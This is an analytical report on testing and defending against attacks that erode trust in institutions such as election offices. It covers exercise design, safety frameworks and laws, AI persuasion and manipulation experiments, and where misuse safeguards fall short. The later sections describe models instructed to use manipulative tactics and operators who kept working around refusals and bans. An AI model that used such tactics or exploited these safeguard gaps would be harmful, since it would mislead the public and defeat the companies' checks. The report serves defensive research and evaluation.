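The organizers should begin by naming the institution and the belief under attack. The belief should be specific enough for a volunteer to rate, such as "The county announced the right winner," which the referees know to be true or false. "Trust in elections" is too broad to test. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier argue that attackers can target a voting system through public beliefs about it, so people who strengthen the system also need to consider how a change such as barring observers would affect those beliefs.

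Next, the organizers write the attacker's instructions, starting from the one-page attacker profile. These should state the goal, the audience, the budget and what would make the attacker give up. They should also say that the team can score in three ways that an ordinary exercise would ignore or count as failure:

- Staff catch the team, and the news makes people doubt a correct result.
- The team claims an attack that never happened, and people believe it.
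- The team provokes the institution into restricting honest users.

The team sets limits before it starts planning. It works on a closed mock network, attacks a fictional county and uses no real person's name. An exercise about trust should also rule out mass violence, because the effect of, say, 32 deaths will far outweigh that of a rumor. An exercise template from Montana DES, the state's emergency services agency, adds two useful rules. Players may use only the communication channels on an agreed list, and a safety controller helps decide whether a real emergency requires a pause.

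This exercise needs the election director, a press officer, a lawyer, the police and whoever answers the phones, as well as the people who defend the computers. Playing together can also help them get to know each other. At an exercise covered by StateScoop, a former head of Pennsylvania's elections recalled that some county election directors didn't know their emergency manager. People should usually play their own roles, because some participants in Iowa said they learned less in someone else's, although another said it gave them new ideas for training.

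Lawyers matter because some responses require a court order, and others may be illegal. Votebeat's *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention* (2026) reports that Nevada's secretary of state prepared court filings before the midterms, with blanks for the names of the litigants and the court. Politico's *How Senate Democrats are planning to push back on potential election interference* describes exercises that rehearsed lawsuits to recover seized ballots, along with messages to counter false claims about the results. A political party can reasonably prepare for a dispute, but a county should invite both parties to its exercise, because rehearsing with only one would give the other a fair reason to be suspicious.

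The simulated public should have two separate groups. Role-players act as reporters, candidates and angry callers, and put pressure on the office. A panel of volunteers sees only what an ordinary resident would see and rates how much they believe the result. Nobody should be in both groups, because someone who has been acting outraged is a poor judge of whether the office was convincing.

The organizers also fix the measures before play begins. Four are useful for an election office:

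- The time to an accurate official statement runs from the first public claim until the office publishes a relevant statement in which everything is true. A false statement doesn't stop the clock.
- Staff-hours consumed are the hours the office spends beyond an ordinary election night.
- Legitimate users blocked are voters, observers and reporters who couldn't do something they were entitled to do.
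- The change in confidence is the difference between the panel's ratings before and after, compared with a group that saw no attack.

The referees let the exercise continue after the office detects the attackers. They end it at a fixed time, such as noon the next day, so neither side can end it by declaring victory. A bank can combine this exercise with its secret technical test by ending the live attack at detection and moving to a closed simulation, where press officers and managers deal with the news.

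The debriefing can follow the EU's model. The testers have four weeks to write their report and the defenders have ten, and both sides must replay the attack together within those ten weeks. In this exercise, the replay should include the panel's ratings and comments, so the press officer can see which sentence people didn't believe.

US counties may have to organize much of this themselves. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA provided free exercises for years, and *Election Security Partners Host 7th Annual Tabletop the Vote Exercise for 2024* (2024) describes a four-day national one. Landers and Adams, in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, report that in August 2026 some state officials found the agency noncommittal about providing more. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reports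 that Minnesota turned to private partners instead. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Election Scenario Test Deck* (2026), a set of scenario cards, would give a small office a cheaper way to start.

### Election night in a fictional county

Suppose a fictional county has a close race for sheriff. It votes on paper and can recount the ballots. Two attacking teams, with ten people each, get 200 staff-hours per team: 140 for planning and 60 for a six-hour exercise. One team must change who wins, and the other must make people disbelieve the true result. Each faces a different response team of similar experience, because staff who had already played one exercise would probably do better in the next.

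The organizers recruit 300 volunteers and randomly divide them into three groups of 100. Each group watches a half-hour version of one evening, told through mock news reports, social media posts and official statements. Two groups see the attacks, and the third sees an ordinary election night. Before and after watching, volunteers rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that the office will announce, or has announced, the right winner. Shandler and colleagues used a similar design in their election study.

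The referees also send the office 500 legitimate questions from mock voters, observers and reporters, so they can count how many go unanswered because of the office's defenses.

The first team gets into the reporting system and changes some totals. Staff notice that the totals don't match the paper records, correct them and explain what happened. The second team breaks in clumsily, expecting staff to notice, and then claims to have changed the results in nine precincts. It also floods the office's inbox with false complaints. The office denies the intrusion, has to withdraw the denial, and closes the inbox.

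The results in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Illustrative result | Team told to change the result | Team told to make the true result disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes in the final count | None | None |
| Time to an accurate official statement | 35 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Extra staff-hours the office used | 22 | 64 |
| Genuine requests blocked, out of 500 | 12 | 380 |
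| Panel's average confidence, before and after | 74 to 71 | 74 to 59 |

Judged only by the final count, the office succeeded equally in both cases. On the ordinary election night, the third group's confidence fell from 74 to 73. After subtracting that 1-point fall, the attacks account for a fall of 2 points in one case and 14 in the other.

The panel needs to be large enough to distinguish such differences from chance. If the change in confidence varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for comparing two groups of 100 is about 5.5 points, so the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance but the 14-point fall almost certainly isn't. With only 12 volunteers in each group, the margin would be about 16 points, and the exercise couldn't reliably detect even a 14-point fall.

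The office itself blocked all 380 requests when it closed the inbox, which is the kind of damage an attacker tries to provoke. Alternatives to closing the inbox are worth testing. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) describes exercises in five US states that included a flood of fake forms and complaints. Participants suggested making submission slightly harder, sorting real complaints from fakes and preparing standard replies. Counting blocked requests would show how many real voters the extra difficulty puts off.

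Participants in those exercises also wanted officials to respond quickly to fabricated evidence, but to investigate possible mistakes before speaking, to avoid retractions. On election night, an office may not know whether it is facing a fabrication or a mistake. It can meet both needs with a short statement of what it has confirmed, what it is still checking and when it will speak again.

The organizers could test this by repeating the exercise with new volunteers and including such a statement after 20 minutes. If confidence fell by 6 points instead of 14, the office would have a reason to adopt the practice. One repetition would still be weak evidence, because the attackers might have played worse the second time.

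Higher confidence isn't always better, so in one version of the evening the referees should plant a real mistake, such as a precinct the office counted twice. If the panel's confidence stays at 74 while the announced total is wrong, the office has persuaded people to believe something false. In a good response, the office would admit the mistake, accept a temporary loss of confidence and show people the correction.

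The ratings are better for comparing two responses than for predicting what people in a real county would think. Volunteers have no stake in a fictional race and no favorite candidate who has just lost. Groups also differ. UBC's *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections* describes a tabletop exercise in which participants in one session began less concerned about AI than those in the other and changed their minds very little. Participants in both sessions thought an incident on the eve of voting was more serious than an earlier one, partly because of its effect on public trust.

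### How the exercise can go wrong

Role-players may panic because they think the script calls for it. The clearest sign is that they react the same way whatever the office does, so that callers are just as angry after a clear explanation as after a clumsy denial. The organizers can privately tell each role-player what would reassure their character, and have a few play people who don't care about the story. Participants are unreliable judges of realism. After an exercise in Iowa, some complained that it was too chaotic and unrealistic, while others praised the chaos for being like real life.

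The attacking team may also drift back to theft or sabotage, especially if its members break into computers for a living. If it does, its planning notes will show many hours on getting access and very few on who will hear about the attack. In the 2019 exercise, the attackers began with false stories about voting machines and ended by crashing buses into voters. A referee can prevent this by asking, for every move, who will learn of it and what they will conclude. If the team has no answer, the move earns no points for distrust.

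An office can score well on some measures by saying nothing all evening. It makes no false statements, uses few staff-hours and may keep the panel calm if the rumor hasn't spread far. Timing the first accurate statement helps correct for this, because an office that never speaks gets the longest possible time. The panel should also rate its confidence again after learning what the office knew and when. This second rating will usually be low for an office that hid a real intrusion, but may not drop at all for one that ignored a trivial rumor.

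When participants fear that findings embarrassing to the institution will leak, they stop admitting mistakes, and the final report becomes vague about who decided what. In their exercise, Jackson and colleagues let people quote remarks but not identify the speaker. After its own, the Bank of England published lessons for the whole sector and left individual firms to handle theirs. The EU rules limit knowledge of a test to those who need it, use code names where possible, and let the authorities keep sensitive information out of reports.

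But secrecy can make a leak worse. An attacker could present a leaked county document headed "make the true result disbelieved" as a real plan. The county should announce in advance that it is holding an exercise, mark every page as fictional and publish a summary afterward. It may need to keep a technical weakness secret until staff have fixed it. If the exercise finds a more basic fault, such as ballots that nobody can account for, the public has a right to know, even though the news will lower trust.

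### Protecting the people involved

The exercise should never involve the public. The attackers must not post on real social networks, call real reporters or send anything to real voters, even briefly or with a plan to correct it later. A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original, and an institution that deceives citizens to test their trust deserves to lose some of that trust. All false material should carry a visible label and stay on the mock network, and the organizers should delete convincing fakes when the debriefing ends.

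Staff also need to know they are in an exercise. Banks test their defenders in secret because people who expect an attack are more alert. A secret test of a press office would be far more dangerous, since a press officer who believes a false story may repeat it to the public. The organizers can keep some of the surprise by telling staff the date but not the scenario. Election workers already face harassment and false accusations, so no one should have to read invented abuse about themselves or their colleagues.

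Volunteers on the panel should agree in advance to watch fictional news that may mislead them, and should be free to leave at any time. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception as soon as they can and to let people withdraw their data. In the debriefing, the organizers should go through each false claim, say what was true in the story, and then explain how real election offices check their counts.

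Fiction can affect trust in real institutions, as it did in the study by Shandler and colleagues. An exercise about a made-up county may do less harm, but the organizers should check by asking volunteers how much they trust their own election office before the exercise, after the debriefing and again a week later. If that trust is still lower, the organizers should contact the volunteers again and change the material before anyone else sees it. They would also be wise to avoid the weeks before an election, when volunteers would have little time to regain confidence before voting.

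## Testing AI models for this capability

A red-team exercise shows how well one institution copes with an attacker who wants to create distrust. A company about to release an AI model needs to know whether the model would make such an attacker much more effective. None of the main safety frameworks and laws clearly requires a company to find out, because most define harm in other terms.

### How frameworks and laws define harm

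OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI used to include persuasion among the risks it tracked in its models. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, graded this risk from low to critical. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The scale measured how far a model could move people toward a belief or action the persuader had chosen, so it would have missed a model that only left people unsure what to believe.

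OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle the risk through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that several people praised the new framework, while some critics objected to the removal.

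The ability to destroy trust in institutions would not easily meet OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A national bank run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but most attacks on trust would cost far less. People also knew how to spread doubt long before 2021, and lost trust can recover.

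In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers harmful manipulation, including campaigns to "manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes". That description fits an attacker who wants to destroy trust in institutions quite well. But OpenAI sets no risk level for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

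Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It covers changes that happen while people interact with the model, so it seems not to cover using the model to write posts for others.

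Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organizations relying on them, and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic's general description of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover a worldwide loss of trust in banks. No threshold is tied to that phrase, but Anthropic must explain in regular risk reports how it chooses the threats it assesses, so it could add this threat to those reports.

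The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that companies must look for other risks to society, including harm to democratic processes, and write scenarios for how each could happen. A scenario about lost trust in institutions would fit this requirement, but the company would still have to decide how much loss of trust is unacceptable.

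California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information. A hoax like the false AP tweet of 2013, which briefly erased far more than $1 billion in share value, would probably not count even if a model had written it, because a person would have decided to post it.

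New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier version of the New York bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final law closely follows California's, and both laws measure harm in casualties and money.

| Framework or law | Treatment of manipulation | Yardstick | Could a loss of trust trigger it? |
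|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | Deaths, injuries and money | Only through an enormous economic loss, and no tracked category covers it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covers it without a risk level | Not yet defined for manipulation | Possibly, through monitoring after release |
| Google | Exploratory threshold | Changed beliefs and behavior that lead to severe harm | Only if it happens in conversation with the model and severe harm follows |
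| Anthropic | No threshold | Specific capabilities, such as help with weapons | Not under any current threshold |
| EU code | One of four risks that companies must assess | Distorted beliefs or behavior | Yes, if the company writes a scenario for it |
| SB 53 | Doesn't list it | Deaths, injuries and property damage in one incident | Very unlikely |
| RAISE Act | Doesn't list it | Much the same as SB 53 | Very unlikely |

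### Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Researchers have good evidence that AI models can change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

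*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people talked to models that supported particular candidates. In the US, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

Schoenegger and colleagues compared a model with people who earned a bonus for being persuasive. Participants took a quiz while the model or a person tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. They followed the model about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were roughly 46% and 35%. This experiment is closer to a test of trust, because the questions had correct answers and participants had to judge whether to rely on someone. But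 it measured trust in the adviser during the quiz, not trust in any institution afterward.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study of AI manipulation so far. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and dietary supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100. A third of them then read one-sided information cards, while the others talked to a model that secretly argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics.

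Afterward, the researchers asked people to act on their views. In the policy studies, for example, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a cause. The petition organizers and the charity were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

On public policy, the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but it made no significant difference to donations. It was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where one version of the model strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and US, so a company can't assume that a test in one country applies elsewhere.

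In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it was only given a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views at about the same rate. Counting manipulative responses is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on readers.

One of the eight tactics was making people doubt their environment, which comes close to what an attacker who wants to spread distrust is after. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model used this tactic. The correlation may not be causal, since the model may have used the tactic more with certain kinds of people. Akbulut and colleagues also treated doubt as a means of winning the argument, so they didn't measure whether the doubt lasted or spread to other subjects.

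The study's two measures of belief would miss doubt almost completely. The first counts people who became more certain of a view they already leaned toward, and the second counts people who crossed the midpoint to the model's side. Neither would count someone whose support for a policy fell from 90 to 55. If the model had left every participant completely undecided, it would have scored zero on both.

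Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly address harm to society and don't test the model as a tool for writing campaign material. Google DeepMind next plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). These extensions are useful, but each could still use the same measures of success.

### When people believe fewer lies and know less

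The experiments on warnings about misinformation measured belief in both true and false claims. A test of AI models needs to measure both too, because an attack that lowers belief in falsehoods can still leave people worse informed by also lowering belief in true claims.

Suppose researchers show people equal numbers of true and false statements about an election office. Before seeing the attack, people accept 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones. Afterward they accept 60% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. The share of statements they judge correctly has fallen from 75% to 70%, but a test that only measured belief in falsehoods would show an improvement of 10 percentage points.

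Discernment, or how well people tell true statements from false ones, is separate from how willing they are to believe things in general. Psychologists measure discernment with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of true statements accepted) − *z*(share of false statements accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. People who can't tell true from false accept both equally often, so their *d′* is 0. In the example, *d′* starts at 0.842 − (−0.524), or 1.366, and falls to 0.253 − (−0.842), or 1.095.

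Response bias is a general tendency to believe or disbelieve. One common measure, *c*, is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed. It is negative when people tend to believe and positive when they tend to disbelieve.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 80% | 60% |
| False statements accepted | 30% | 20% |
| Statements judged correctly | 75% | 70% |
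| Discernment (*d′*) | 1.366 | 1.095 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.159 | 0.294 |

The attack made people more cautious and also worse at telling true statements from false ones. If their bias had shifted by this much with no loss of discernment, they would have accepted about 65% of true statements and 16% of false ones. They actually accepted fewer true statements and more false ones.

Accuracy falls more when most statements are true, as in ordinary news. With 960 true statements and 40 false ones, people would judge about 80% correctly before the attack and 61% afterward. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy for a realistic mix as well as *d′*, which doesn't depend on the mix.

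The list of statements should also include true criticisms of the office and false praise. If every true statement praised the office and every false one criticized it, someone who simply trusted the office would get a perfect score. With a mixed list, people who become better at spotting the office's real faults will score higher, even though they think less of it.

### Designing a test of trust

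An evaluator could build the test around a fictional election office with a published record of past counts. The fictional setting protects a real office and lets the evaluator know exactly which statements are true. Participants would first read the record and then join one of four groups at random:

- The control group sees ordinary news about the office.
- The non-AI group sees attack material that small teams made with a search engine and ordinary software.
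- The AI group sees material that similar teams made with the same time and money, plus the model.
- The criticism group sees an accurate report of a real mistake in the fictional record.

The uplift is the difference between the non-AI and AI groups. Several teams should work on each kind of material, because with only one team per group, a talented writer could make the model seem dangerous. The criticism group is a check on the test itself. If its members lose some trust but keep or improve their discernment, the test can distinguish honest reporting from an attack.

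OpenAI tests for its tracked risks using a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. The same approach makes sense here, since it separates what the model can do from how well the safeguards work. Some participants should also talk to the model, because a conversation may persuade people whom an article wouldn't.

Everyone would rate their trust in the office and in unrelated institutions, such as a hospital and the national weather service, from 0 to 10. They would also judge the list of true and false statements. If only trust in the office falls, the attack planted a belief about one target. If trust in the weather service falls too, the attack spread general doubt, and a fictional story has harmed trust in something real.

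Participants' ratings have no consequences for them, so the test should also measure what they do. Putting a small amount of money at stake can directly test whether they rely on the office without checking its work. Suppose participants earn $2 for naming the true winner of a fictional race. They can accept the office's announcement for free or pay 50 cents to see the paper record, which is always right.

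If the office is right 95% of the time, people who rely on it earn $1.90 on average and people who check earn $1.50. If it is right only 60% of the time, relying on it earns $1.20, so checking is better. Researchers should run both versions. A well-informed person would rely on the first office and check the second. An attack has done damage if people start paying to check the reliable office, or if they stop treating the two offices differently.

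The follow-up should come after about four weeks. The effects of warnings about misinformation disappeared within a week, and an attack's effects might fade as quickly. Participants who return may be more trusting than those who don't, so researchers should compare the dropouts in each group. If researchers debrief participants about the deception on the first day, they can't measure how long the attack's effects would have lasted, but if they wait, participants spend a month believing something false.

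A reasonable compromise is to tell all participants at the start that the office and the news are fictional, and give the full explanation at the end. The early warning will probably make the effects smaller. Anyone who withdraws early should get the explanation immediately. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been false, and a trust test could do the same. The researchers should publish their measures and results but keep the most effective attack material private.

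### How many people the test needs

Changes in trust are often small, and small changes are expensive to detect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's ratings and *δ* is the smallest difference the test should detect. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would find a real difference of that size four times out of five.

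If ratings on the 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the evaluator wants to detect a change of 0.2 points, each group needs about 2,450 people, or 9,800 across four groups. If a fifth of them don't return after four weeks, the evaluator has to recruit about 12,250.

A change of 0.2 points is a realistic target. After the eight European terrorist attacks described earlier, the clearest average change on the same scale was about 0.14 points. Detecting a 0.14-point change would take about 5,000 people per group. The nine DeepMind studies had about 370 people per group if participants were divided evenly. Studies with groups that small could reliably detect only changes of about half a point or more.

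Measuring trust beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating cuts that number roughly in half, to about 1,250 per group. Using material from many teams raises the number again, because some of the variation comes from differences between teams rather than between readers.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A fall of 0.2 points could mean that everyone became slightly less trusting, or that 4% of people lost five points while the rest didn't change. The second result might matter more, for example if those people stopped voting or began to threaten election workers. Researchers should report how many people had large changes, although they would need an even bigger sample to estimate this well.

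All this is expensive for a test that a company might repeat for every new model. A cheaper approach is to run the full study occasionally and use small studies or automated tests in between to check whether a new model writes noticeably stronger material. AI systems simulating readers could help choose material, but they can't show how real people would respond. In the DeepMind work, the model even used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real ones.

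### When crude methods already work

The Internet Research Agency tried to cast doubt on a US election with about a hundred Instagram accounts and a website. Others have done the same with voter lists that anyone can buy. An attacker who can get attention this way may have little use for an AI model.

Suppose material made without AI lowers trust in the fictional office by 0.5 points, and material made with AI lowers it by 0.6. The uplift is only 0.1 points, so a company that completely blocked this use of its model would prevent a sixth of the damage. An evaluator would need about 9,800 people per group to detect the difference. If an uplift this small is typical, defenders would do better to spend their money on getting evidence to the public faster than on restricting models.

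But this comparison gives each participant the same amount of material, and a model may help mainly by producing more of it. If $1,000 pays for material that reaches 10,000 people without AI and 50,000 with AI, the total effect could be six times as large even though the effect on each reader is only 20% larger. Evaluators should therefore compare teams with equal budgets as well as readers with equal exposure.

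The larger figure is easy to exaggerate. Writing is only part of an attacker's work, and many campaigns with plenty of content have had hardly any readers. Evaluators should base estimates of reach on real campaigns. Assuming that five times as many posts means five times as many readers would repeat the weakest step in the UK study of AI-written bank rumors.

A model is more likely to make a difference on tasks that crude methods do badly, such as holding long conversations with thousands of people or writing convincingly in a language the attacker doesn't speak. Test results also depend on the baseline. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI often compares with the tools of 2021. These comparisons show what AI as a whole has changed. To decide whether releasing one more model would make things worse, a company also needs to compare it with models that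 attackers can already use.

### Many small acts

Testing one article or one conversation can't show what happens when people see hundreds of them. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who spread harmful content for money may each have little effect, but could influence opinion widely when many act at once. California's law applies to damage from a single incident, so it wouldn't cover harm that built up this way.

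Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* takes repeated exposure into account. The fact-checking charity examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, either directly or by adding to similar claims, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. But 94 of the 112 were substantially misleading, and Full Fact argues that they gave the public more reasons to distrust information.

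This was a risk assessment, so it doesn't show that trust fell, and the items weren't a representative sample. The approach is still useful because it focuses on what a false claim adds to the claims people have already seen.

Whether small harms accumulate depends on how quickly people regain trust. Suppose an attacker causes one minor incident a week, and each lowers average trust, scored out of 10, by 0.02 points. If nobody recovers, the loss after a year is about one point. If people recover a tenth of the accumulated loss every week, the loss levels off at 0.2 points. An evaluator would need about 245,000 people per group to detect the effect of one such incident.

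A better experiment would expose people to material repeatedly over several weeks, vary the amount, and measure how fast trust returns after the exposure stops. It would also show whether people get used to the attacks. OpenAI reasonably argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand, since a company can connect many small requests from the same group. But those requests don't show how the public reacts, so the company would have to combine its records with independent surveys.

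### Should a loss of trust be a threshold?

A threshold is a level of capability at which a company promises to act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Critics have at least three good reasons to object to extending thresholds to cover a model's ability to help destroy trust in institutions.

Evaluators can describe a working biological weapon, but trust is vaguer, and nobody knows how far it has to fall before the losers of an election refuse to accept the result. A precise test solves part of this problem. "Participants pay to check an office that is right 95% of the time" is at least as clear as some existing thresholds, including Google's "substantially change beliefs". Evaluators would still have to work out how much real damage a given score in an experiment would lead to, which is harder.

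A trust threshold could also become political. An AI company would be deciding how much people ought to trust their government, and officials could press it to restrict models that help reporters find corruption. This danger would be serious if the threshold measured trust alone, but measuring discernment instead removes much of it because accurate criticism then counts as a benefit. People from outside the company and the government should still choose the statements and leave out any whose truth is seriously disputed.

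The reversibility objection is that lost trust can return, whereas deaths from a biological weapon are permanent. Google uses a related argument to recommend only moderately strict security for models that reach its manipulation threshold. It expects harm to come more slowly than in other areas and thinks society can defend itself.

Some social defenses, such as deposit insurance, work whether or not people believe anyone. Others, such as official corrections and fact-checks, depend on the trust that the attacker is trying to destroy. Recovery can also come too late. Depositors may regret a run on a sound bank within a week, but the bank may have closed by then. Residents who ignored a true flood warning can't go back and leave their houses. The possibility of recovery is therefore a stronger reason to concentrate on situations with a deadline than to ignore trust altogether.

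A threshold that could stop a release would be premature, mainly because no published experiment has measured how much AI helps an attacker who wants to spread general doubt. Companies could run the test first and publish the results, even if they show no effect. This testing would fit OpenAI's existing "research categories", which cover capabilities the company wants to understand before it sets limits.

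A firmer rule would make sense if teams with a model reduced people's willingness to rely on an accurate office much more than teams with the same budget and no model. The effect would also have to last for a month and appear in more than one country. If several large studies found almost no difference, companies would have good reason to leave trust out of their thresholds and watch for real campaigns instead.

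## Checking which AI safeguards assume a different attacker

A developer needs to know whether its existing safeguards would stop people from using its model to destroy trust in institutions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That description fits a request for help making a weapon better than a request for a polite letter of complaint, which does harm only when someone sends an election office ten thousand of them. Even for biological misuse, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. But a developer can already check what each safeguard assumes about the attacker.

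### Three questions for each safeguard

1. What do the designers assume the attacker wants? They may assume that the attacker wants money, or that the attacker needs a specific result.
2. Does the safeguard still work if the attacker doesn't mind getting caught, or benefits from it?
3. If it doesn't, can the developer repair it, or does it need another measure alongside it?

The two assumptions about motive need separate answers because they fail in different ways. A fee that makes spam unprofitable has less effect on someone who isn't trying to make money. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions works equally well against people who would sell them and people who would use them, but it doesn't stop someone who only wants to start a bomb scare.

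It also matters whether the attacker tolerates exposure (a low *F* in the payoff formula) or wants it (a high *P*). An account ban won't deter an attacker who tolerates exposure, and it may reward one who wants it.

### Refusals and classifiers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards for an imaginary AI company. The company trains its model to refuse requests that might contribute to large-scale harm, and automated filters called classifiers check each request and answer. Real companies use similar measures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block work on ransomware or the theft of large amounts of data.

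These safeguards don't depend on the attacker wanting money, but they work best when the attacker needs something recognizably dangerous. A campaigner, a teacher and an attacker could all ask a model for forty letters complaining about long lines at polling places. The harm depends on who sends the letters and whom they pretend to be, which a filter can't detect. A company that blocked every such request would mostly block honest people.

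Refusals catch some deceptive material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, with about a thousand fake accounts, for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused some of the operators' requests and identified one invented dossier as political defamation. The operators kept building the platform until Anthropic removed their account.

An operation can also continue without the model's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The refusal may have slowed the planners or lowered the quality of their work, but the case doesn't show by how much.

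Developers can partly repair these safeguards by writing rules about deception as well as dangerous topics. A request to write as forty invented residents is more suspicious than a request for forty arguments against a policy. Novelists also invent characters, so one such request should rarely lead to more than a closer look.

### Prices, limits, identity checks and bans

Higher prices deter attackers who want a profit. Suppose a scammer earns an average of two cents from each message and pays one cent to produce it. If the cost rises to three cents, the scam loses money and the scammer has a reason to stop. An attacker who wants to spread distrust and has $1,000 to spend can continue, but can now produce only about 33,000 messages instead of 100,000. Usage limits have much the same effect.

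Identity checks and bans assume that attackers want to stay unidentified or would struggle to replace a lost account. Clymer and colleagues combine the two, so that a banned user has trouble opening a new account and attracts suspicion by trying. In serious cases, the company also reports the user to the authorities. This should work against a novice who fears the police, but less well against a government employee whose government won't prosecute them.

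Persistent users do come back. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories in support of a political party. The company banned the accounts but expected the person to open new ones, so it also built detection around the operation's typical behavior. This is a better defense against someone who doesn't mind losing an account, because it doesn't depend on the ban to deter them.

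Someone who wants to portray an AI company as a censor could publish a ban notice as evidence, and would have a good case if the company had banned a genuine critic. Companies can reduce this risk by telling users which rule they broke and letting them appeal. They don't have to reveal how they detected the violation.

### Safety cases that count on attackers giving up

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues base theirs on how much effort a misuser will spend before giving up. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The company estimates the risk in four steps:

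1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A paid red team tries to get the model to fulfill them, and the company records how long this takes.
3. A separate team estimates how much time a ban would cost a misuser, and the company adds this to the total.
4. Experts estimate how long misusers are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of time.

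The expected harm per year is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

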